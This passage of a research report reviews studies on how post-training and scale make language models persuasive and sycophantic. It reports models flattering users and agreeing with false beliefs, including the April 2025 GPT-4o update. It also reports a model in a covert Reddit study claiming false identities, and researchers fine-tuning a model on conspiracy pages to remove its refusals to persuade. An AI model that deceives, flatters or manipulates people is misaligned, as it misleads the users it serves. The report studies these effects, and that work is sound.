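The comparison between the GPT-4o versions has a different weakness, which is that OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between August 2024 and March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale and attribute the difference to post-training. That is reasonable given that both were released under the same name, but outsiders could not distinguish the effect from that of additional pretraining. There is also no evidence that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive. The newer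 version made more factual claims, though its claims were less accurate, and it may have improved on technical tests too.

The comparison also sets the largest post-training difference the researchers found at the frontier (3.50 pp) against the average return to scale across all their models (1.59 pp). If they had tested only the older GPT-4o, the frontier results would have given much weaker grounds for preferring post-training to scale.

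The first experiment includes a cleaner comparison, between two versions of Qwen1.5-72B with the same number of parameters and the same amount of pretraining text. The researchers chat-tuned one version, and the model's developer post-trained the other. The chat-tuned version shifted opinion by 6.26 pp and the developer's version by 8.68 pp, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. At the chat-tuned slope, the 2.4 pp difference is equivalent to about 21 times the compute. This is good evidence that ordinary post-training, with no known aim of persuasion, can affect persuasiveness as much as a tenfold increase in scale. But the chat-tuning was a single round of imitation on generic conversations, so the difference may be due as much to the limits of that tuning as to the quality of the developer's post-training.

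### What larger models do better in single messages

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of written messages, may explain why larger models are more persuasive. The researchers had 24 models write a total of 720 messages on ten American political issues, and showed them to adults in the United States. The 25,982 participants included a control group that read nothing and a group that read messages written by people. As in the later study, the researchers gave the open base models the same fine-tuning.

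They measured model size in parameters and used natural logarithms. Each unit increase in the logarithm added 1.26 pp, or 2.9 pp for ten times the parameters. This slope is not directly comparable with a slope for compute. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute, and the slope falls to about 1.45 pp per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to the result for conversations.

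In 2024 the researchers stressed diminishing returns, but in 2025 they stressed reliable gains. Both descriptions fit a log-linear relationship, in which each doubling of parameters adds the same 0.9 pp but requires twice as many additional parameters as the last doubling. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models in the 2024 study, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

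To find out why larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message from 0 to 3 for task completion, based on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned position. According to the fitted curve, models with an average score of 2 or less persuaded nobody. Length, reading difficulty, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

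Size still helped by making models complete the task more reliably, but the adjustment for task completion removes that benefit from the estimate. The result suggests that the benefit runs out, since the leading models already had perfect task-completion scores in 2024 and greater size could not raise them. However, the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and size and task completion were so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

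The later paper on conversations does not make this adjustment. Its smallest chat-tuned model moved people by only 1.24 pp, barely distinguishable from zero, as expected of a model that often loses track of the conversation. If much of the 6.8 pp came from models becoming able to argue coherently, more scale will add less than 1.59 pp per order of magnitude, and the advantage of post-training at the frontier is larger than the compute equivalents suggest. But a conversation leaves more room for improvement than a short message, because the model has to answer objections it could not foresee. Larger models may keep getting better at that even after their prose is flawless.

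The 2024 study also contains evidence that more extensive post-training does not make a model more persuasive. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on only 10,000 general instruction examples, was as persuasive as Meta's own extensively post-trained version. The Qwen models showed the opposite result. The difference may come from the format, since writing a short message is less demanding than holding a conversation, or from what the two companies did to their models.

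### Why supervised fine-tuning helped in another study

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning increased persuasiveness and that preference training added nothing. This seems to be the opposite of the result for the Llama models, where imitation failed and a reward model worked.

They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused instructions to make a text more persuasive, so they fine-tuned it on web pages that promoted conspiracy theories, and the refusals stopped. Next they fine-tuned it on claims paired with arguments, from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic. In the last stage they used preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim. In each pair, one argument had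 shifted readers' ratings more than the other. For each pair the method minimises

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the winning argument than that of the losing one, and τ sets the target that h should reach. Unlike best-of-k selection, this changes the persuader's own weights.

In the experiment, 835 Americans each read texts on ten issues. The texts were tailored to the reader, except in a control group that read neutral ones. Opinions shifted by an average of 0.103 units on the rating scale after texts by the conspiracy-trained model and 0.178 after texts by the model with persuasive fine-tuning, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). Preference optimization raised the average shift to 0.185, a further gain of only d = 0.03.

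The most important difference between the two studies is what they compared the fine-tuned model with. Hackenburg and colleagues used a chat-tuned model that was already following an instruction to persuade, while Dalmiere and colleagues used a model whose most recent training had taught it to produce conspiracy pages. Fine-tuning on claims and arguments may simply have taught that model to argue for a given position. This would improve task completion, which the 2024 study found makes a great difference among models that lack it. A comparison with the model before its conspiracy training could have tested this explanation, but the experiment did not include one.

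The training examples also differed. Dalmiere and colleagues used complete arguments, each written for a known claim, and their model then wrote the same sort of text. The British study used 9,000 conversations in which people had changed their minds. Some of those people were probably easy to persuade, whatever the model wrote, and a model can't learn which replies made the difference by imitating only successful conversations. The reward model was trained to predict the outcome on a much larger set that included weaker conversations, so it could learn what distinguished effective replies from ineffective ones.

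The two results may also be closer than they look. Both studies fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and in the British study that model gained 0.79 pp, from 5.93 to 6.72, while the 405B model hardly changed. The d of 0.30 is also larger than it would be for single issues, because averaging each person's answers over ten issues reduces noise and therefore the standard deviation.

The lack of a further gain from preference optimization is weak evidence that the method doesn't work. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so the model had little new to learn from them. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the rates tried for persuasive fine-tuning. Low rates are common in preference optimization, but this one may have left the model almost unchanged. The researchers also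 chose among training settings by asking another language model whether the output was coherent or gibberish, so they didn't select for persuasiveness at that step.

Other results in the study call for caution. GPT-4's texts persuaded readers no more than the neutral texts did, even though GPT-4 was told to persuade and given information about the reader. This conflicts with the 2024 study, in which GPT-4 Turbo was among the more persuasive models. A supplementary analysis also puts GPT-4 well above the neutral text at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages for the two. The study was also not preregistered. It shows that fine-tuning can make a poorly prepared model more persuasive, but gives little reason to expect the same for a model that already argues well.

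### Reinforcement learning against simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning could train the persuader directly on whether it succeeds, but this takes thousands of conversations, each with a listener who reports an opinion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used language models as the listeners.

They based their method on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone with information can influence a rational decision-maker. The sender chooses what to reveal, and the receiver updates their beliefs and picks the best action in light of them. Revealing everything is often not the sender's best policy, because some facts favour the other side. In the experiments, the receiver's action was to choose one of seven stances on a claim, from 1 for strong opposition to 7 for strong support. The sender's reward was

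r = v(a) − v₀,

where v(a) is the score of the stance the receiver ended up with and v₀ is the score expected without persuasion.

The sender was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the receiver during training was Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights stayed fixed. Over three rounds of conversation, training raised the sender's average gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With a single message, the gain rose from −0.01 to 0.03. These figures describe simulated opinions on a seven-point scale and cannot be converted into percentage points of human agreement.

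Models of other sizes that did not receive this reinforcement learning allow a rough comparison between the effects of training and scale. Against the same listener over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.42 points and Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.44, so reinforcement learning brought the 3B model close to models from the same family up to 23 times larger. GPT-4o gained 0.62 and DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27, more than three times as much as the trained 3B model. It isn't clear whether scale or post-training explains the lead of these two models, because they differ from the small Llama in both.

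A persuader trained in this way may learn quirks of its listener rather than anything that would work on people. Cheng and You tested for this by changing the listener. The trained model still did better than the untrained one, by only 0.06 or 0.07 points with a Qwen listener and by 0.24 or 0.33 with a Mistral listener, depending on the training algorithm. The choice of listener mattered far more than the training. The untrained 3B model gained 0.21 points with the Llama listener and 1.34 with the Mistral one.

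The researchers also asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading the Llama listener. The reviewers generally found the listener's changes of opinion reasonable in both direction and size, but the researchers did not measure whether the arguments changed the reviewers' own opinions.

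## Whether trained persuasiveness is social skill or volume of information

A change in someone's opinion does not show what caused it. Post-training may have taught models to work out what a listener cares about and answer the doubt that matters most to that person, or it may just have taught them to state more facts in the same nine minutes. A sceptic can therefore object that the gains described so far have little to do with social skill, because training led models to make more factual claims, and enough claims will persuade people whoever makes them. The objection matters for the wider argument because benchmarks do test the recall of facts, so if persuasiveness is mostly recall, it is less likely to diverge from technical capability.

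### Claims per conversation

Much of the evidence for the objection comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which each model argued under one of eight instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use a technique from persuasion research, such as moral reframing, in which the persuader presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Both techniques require what people ordinarily mean by social skill, but both moved opinion less than the simplest instruction did. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by an average of 10.60 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the simplest instruction.

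Information about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the person's initial rating and written explanation of it, and in other conditions the researchers also used details such as age and party in the training data. Personalisation added 0.43 pp on average, and no version added more than 1 pp.

The researchers then had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the study, and 75% among developer-tuned models.

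The two versions of GPT-4o fit this pattern. The newer version made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction and fewer than 10 with the other instructions. Its persuasive advantage over the older version was also largest with the information instruction.

The number of claims explains much less of the reward model's effect. In the chat-tuned Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that accounts for 0.35 pp of a 2.32 pp gain, or about 15%. In the developer-tuned models in the third experiment, it added 0.32 claims, which would explain 0.10 pp of a 0.80 pp gain. The per-claim figure comes from differences between instructions, so it may not apply to a reward model choosing among replies, and an extra claim probably adds more in a conversation that contains few. But to explain the whole gain for the Llama models, each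 claim would have to add about 2 pp, nearly seven times the average. Most of the reward model's effect therefore seems to come from something other than the number of claims. It may have chosen more relevant claims, clearer wording or a better tone, but the claim counts cannot distinguish between these.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81% as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. The table compares the effects on persuasiveness and accuracy in percentage points.

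| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o compared with the older version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, chat-tuned Llama models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, same models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate information, Llama 405B | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The information instruction also lowered accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

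Across the whole study, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. This suggests that false claims don't persuade better, even though a model can make invented evidence as striking as it likes. The last row of the table offers weaker support: Llama 405B became less accurate but no more persuasive when told to fabricate, though the instruction lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points. A more likely explanation for the link between persuasion and inaccuracy is that a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones.

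Listeners hardly penalised the errors. In a later study of human and AI persuaders, described below, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These findings weaken the suggestion that trained persuasiveness is just technical capability. People in these experiments responded to claims whether or not the claims were correct. Developers could therefore make a model more persuasive by training it to make more claims, without teaching it anything that would raise its score on a knowledge benchmark, which counts only correct answers.

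### Models against champion debaters

If volume of information persuades people, models should beat even excellent human persuaders, because nobody can type as fast. The 2025 paper made this prediction, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 listeners exchanged text messages with a person or a model without being told which. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all received the information instruction.

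The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to professionals. The table gives their effect on opinion relative to the control group, and the models' lead over them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (pp) | Models' lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
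| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and earned more the better they did relative to the models.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 pp. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so differences between the people who preferred each one could have affected the comparison.

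In the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect increased by only 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. The models' lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. (The 6.0 compares the debaters only with the models in the first experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses the models' results from all three.)

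The same experiment also made some of the models write shorter messages more slowly. In the first experiment, debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. The restricted models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds. Their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6), and they were 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted models.

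### What the speed limit shows

The researchers randomly assigned listeners to slowed or unrestricted models, so the restriction caused the 4.2 percentage point difference. Without longer and faster messages, the models would have had no lead over the coached debaters. But the restriction changed several things at once, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

The number of factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Shorter messages also leave less room to explain a point or acknowledge what the other person said. A wait of a minute and a half gives people time to think of counterarguments, and it made the models seem 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. To separate these effects, an experiment would need one model that writes long messages slowly and another that writes short ones immediately.

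With the slowed models, listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the restriction mainly reduced information and had less effect on warmth or rapport. The relative sizes of the drops fit that conclusion, but the drop in feeling understood is hard to dismiss because it was more than half as large as the drops in argument strength and learning. Longer replies may have made people feel better understood, or people who found the arguments convincing may have rated everything about their partner more highly.

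The researchers also compared the number of claims with persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. On a logarithmic scale, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. When they adjusted for it, the difference between humans and models was no longer statistically significant. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and groups that made more of them differed in other ways too.

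The number of claims cannot fully explain the study's results. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 54%, or about 1.6 claims per conversation, to roughly 4.6. The slowed models made about 12 and persuaded people no better. The debaters may have picked better claims, presented them better, or benefited from sounding human. If this was social skill, the humans had more of it. But the slowed models were still very good persuaders, since they matched coached champions at human speed, which few people could do. The restriction only removed their lead.

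Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims might persuade people because each one adds something, because a long list looks like a strong case, or because one of the claims is more likely to suit the listener. If the last explanation is right, volume would substitute for understanding people, since a persuader fast enough to offer every argument doesn't need to work out which one will persuade a particular listener. That would also fit o3's record in the persuasion game described earlier, where it outperformed human persuaders on human targets despite being poor at finding out what a target knew.

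### Persuading people to give money

The fourth experiment measured behavior rather than opinions. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to a control group, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence.

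This result is harder to explain by volume of information alone. Information was still central, since the model had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, and they chose the kind of information that had worked in that research. People also rated the model above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal. The largest difference was in how much the partner had helped them plan to act. These ratings are only impressions, and people who felt convinced may have rated everything highly. The experiment did not include a slowed model, so it does not show how much of the model's lead came from speed.

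### Sounding persuasive and winning the argument

A model can produce an impressive volume of argument without arguing well. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to separate quality from volume using PERSUASIO, a platform that runs debates under formal rules. Debaters may make a claim, ask for a reason, give one, question a claim, concede or retract. They lose if they concede their opponent's original claim or withdraw their own. A debate that goes on too long is a draw.

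Thirteen computer science students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium took part in 192 debates about government intervention in Britain. Each model had a plain version, a version that divided the work among several cooperating agents, and a version that also retrieved arguments from a database. The researchers ranked the debaters by their results. They made a second ranking by having 3,234 people read pairs of short excerpts and choose the more persuasive speaker.

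Readers ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students. In the ranking by results, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. With retrieval, each model seemed more persuasive to readers but ranked lower by results than it did without retrieval. GPT-4o with retrieval ranked first with readers and thirteenth by results. One would expect this pattern if extra material impresses readers without making the argument harder to defeat.

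Robinson and colleagues describe this as a systematic gap between fluency and the strength of an argument, and suggest that post-training for human approval may contribute to it. Their data support a more modest conclusion. The models still did better overall, with an average rank by results of 8 compared with about 14 for the students, and students took all of the lowest eight places. The researchers also did not vary post-training, so they could not test whether it caused the gap.

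The formal results may not measure logic very well either. Each model judged its own concessions and retractions, so a model could avoid defeat by never reporting any, while one prone to agreeing might concede a sound position. Not every pair of debaters met, there was only one topic, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the rankings could be due to chance. Readers judged which speaker was more persuasive, but nobody measured whether the readers' views changed. PERSUASIO adds a reason not to treat perceived persuasiveness as a measure of reasoning, but it provides little evidence about actual influence.

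### From paid conversations to the world outside

Even a large gain in the laboratory might bring little gain in influence, partly because the effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments to rate the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people from the donation experiment got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

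Several writers argue that AI has much less influence in practice than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-persuade experts. He argues that if this ability carried over to the real world, its effects should be visible, but he finds no evidence of them. His explanation is that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

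Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also points out that researchers pay people to talk to the model in an experiment, while a campaign has to find people and interest them first. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but small, given that generating the text costs almost nothing.

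In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places current AI between the median human and the median professional in persuasiveness. He accepts that models beat experts in experiments but gives more weight to how little effect he sees outside them. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion, because Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what large numbers of people take for granted, none of which is tested by a single conversation about policy. He also notes that the donation experiment involved fractions of a pound, so it may not predict how people decide about larger sums.

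One reply is that these writers have found a limit on reach rather than ability. The limit may also be looser than they suggest, because people often start conversations with chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes American candidates who are changing what they publish online because voters ask chatbots about them. These chatbots don't have to compete for attention, though they usually aren't instructed to persuade.

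The same report quotes David Rand, a researcher at Cornell University, on an experiment before the 2024 American election. He says conversations averaging about six minutes had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement, and he also credits the amount of information models can provide. But an advertisement reaches people who never asked for it. If a conversation is four times as effective but only one person in 50 agrees to have it, an advertisement that everyone sees has over 12 times the total effect.

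A second reply is that experiments fail to bring out everything the models can do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, it scored at about the 78th percentile relative to human replies. When researchers in Zurich secretly used it on the forum itself, it seems to have reached the 98th percentile. Drawing out more of the model's ability may not explain the difference, since one test used ratings and the other used live discussions. In the live test, the model also claimed false identities, including that of a rape victim. This suggests that a model free to deceive may be more influential than one bound by the rules of an ethical experiment. But the researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so the result is hard to check.

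AI may also already affect opinion in ways that are hard to observe. If 5% of adults each had one conversation as effective as those in the expert study, all arguing for the same side, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points immediately and 0.1 points after ten months. An ordinary opinion poll could not reliably detect either change, and the shift would be smaller still if both sides used the same models. The lack of visible effects is weak evidence against a modest influence, but much stronger evidence against one large enough to swing national opinion. This explanation works only if the average effect so far is small.

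### What is left of "social skill"

This report defines social influence skill as the ability to change people's minds through conversation. Under that definition, persuading people by quickly supplying a lot of relevant information still counts as social skill. Post-training did increase social skill in this sense, at least in text conversations with strangers who had agreed to take part.

The evidence that training taught models to understand people is much weaker. Personalisation added little persuasiveness, and instructing models to show empathy or attend to a person's values worked less well than simply instructing them to persuade. The gain from the reward model is the best place to look for such an ability, because little of that gain came from making more claims, but nobody has yet shown which qualities the reward model selected for.

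The experiments also don't support conclusions about a third, broader sense of the term, which includes winning attention, earning trust over months and influencing people who would prefer not to talk. The experiments provide the listener and end after a single conversation, so a persuasion gain of 3 pp might make a model more influential in all of these ways or in none.

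## Agreeableness: what training on human approval rewards

The models in the persuasion experiments were told to persuade, but an assistant can become agreeable without anyone asking it to. Developers train models on human approval because it makes them more useful. People preferred InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to an untuned model over a hundred times its size. But people also tend to like hearing that they are right, and RLHF can turn this slight preference into a strong habit of agreeing with users.

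### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose a reply that agrees with it over one that corrects it 62% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the agreeing reply about 0.5 higher, because σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62.

Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards replies with higher scores. The formula given earlier for the ideal result can be rewritten as

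q ∝ p × exp(r/β).

Here p and q are a reply's probabilities before and after training, r is its score and β is the weight of the drift penalty. (In the persuasion results, β stood for the return to compute.) Suppose β is 0.25, agreeing replies score 0.5 higher than others, and the model agreed in 40% of its replies before training. Its odds of agreeing were then 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises them to 4.9. The model then agrees 83% of the time.

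How often the model agrees depends as much on the penalty as on the raters' preference. With the same reward advantage of 0.5, it would agree in 52% of its replies if β were 1 and in 97% if β were 0.125.

Best-of-k selection can have an even stronger effect. If every agreeing reply scores higher than every correcting one, best-of-k selection returns an agreeing reply whenever at least one candidate agrees. With 12 independent candidates, each with a 40% chance of agreeing, this happens with probability 1 − 0.6¹², or 99.8%. The size of the scoring advantage makes no difference, because selection depends only on the ranking. With a real reward model, the scores of the two kinds of reply overlap, so the effect is weaker.

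In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this argument. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When the penalty is strong (large β), this amounts to comparing average scores. When it is weak, a few replies with very high scores can determine whether agreement rises. For example, if all correcting replies score 0.2, and agreeing replies score 0 except for one in 20 that scores 2, correcting replies have the higher average. If the model agrees 40% of the time before training, training with β at 2 lowers that rate very slightly, but training with β at 0.25 raises it to 98%, because the model learns to produce the rare high-scoring reply.

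The effect is small if the model initially almost never agreed with the false belief. In the original example, a model that agreed 1% of the time at first would end up agreeing only 7% of the time. Amplification is therefore mainly a danger when the initial rate of agreement isn't close to 0% or 100%.

### What people reward

The reward model favours agreement only if raters favour it when they compare agreeing replies with correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward model's preference depends on the average log-odds of these choices, so a majority for agreement in most pairs is not always enough. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative and the reward model favours correction.

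An early study of real ratings, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found a preference for agreement alongside a preference for truth. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic and used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which reply people had preferred. Its accuracy was 71.3% on pairs not used to fit it, about the same as that of a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

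Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but even a small effect can change a model's behavior considerably. In the invented example, if raters chose agreement 56% of the time, its reward advantage would be 0.24, which would raise agreement from 40% to 64%.

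Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, judged whether the user's claim was valid before judging the reply. Their grader, a language model, matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items. They applied it to the Anthropic dataset, to votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts) and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

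The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. It shows this difference for all comparisons and for the subset in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

| Dataset | All comparisons | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | +10.6 | +3.4 |
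| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

A tie was the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They add that a model trained on many valid claims could still learn, more generally, that agreement is rewarded.

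The large figure for Chatbot Arena may reflect how raters see their task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters there may pick the reply they personally prefer, while raters for Community Alignment may give more weight to values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because a person who holds a misconception will favour replies that share it. The data in the table are not enough to test either idea, because the datasets differ in many ways, including topics and the models that wrote the replies.

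### Optimizing against real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As k increased, best-of-k selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

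The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on one question and reduce it on another. A model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its supervised fine-tuned predecessor, even though the reward models scored corrections higher on most questions. A strong preference for sycophancy on a minority of questions may have outweighed a weak preference for correction on the majority.

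Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant released in 2023. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to go along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to accept the wrong attribution and to praise arguments that the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it.

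Whether a correction explains the mistake also affects the reward it receives. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, sampled many replies agreeing with each one, and used best-of-k selection to get convincing ones. Claude 2's reward model preferred these sycophantic replies to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

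### Scale can raise sycophancy too

Sycophancy in older models supports the argument's second premise, that post-training matters more than added scale, less than one might expect. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had simulated users introduce themselves and state their views before asking a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or AI research. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, more often chose the answer that matched the user's view. The amount of RLHF made little difference by comparison, and models that had received none were already sycophantic.

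In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the same three kinds of question and found that sycophancy also rose with size. It rose by 19.8% from 8 billion parameters to 62 billion, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of tasks, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model.

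The instruction tuning did not involve rewards for approval, so RLHF cannot be the only cause of sycophancy. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models never learned from the tuning data to distinguish a user's opinions from the user's instructions. They also suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's stated view. If so, training determines whether a model uses that ability to tell users what they want to hear.

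The effect of scale may depend on the model family. On one of the same tests, OpenAI's base models agreed with the user only slightly more often than chance, and larger ones were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Some of the company's fine-tuned models, however, were clearly sycophantic.

### Sycophancy in recent models

More recent models still often agree with users who are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which the user simply stated a belief about the answer. Models from seven families agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%.

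Some developers now have a language model score replies against written criteria instead of relying on human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this could also produce sycophancy. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were especially likely to make a model judge favour agreement. They then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on criteria that either emphasised these values or played them down. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the first kind agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Criteria based on randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The reward can therefore favour agreement without any human rater, but the effect was small even with values chosen to produce it.

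Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Because the profile doesn't change the model's weights, a company could make its assistant more sycophantic just by adding a memory feature, and testing the model without that feature wouldn't reveal the increase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

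OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

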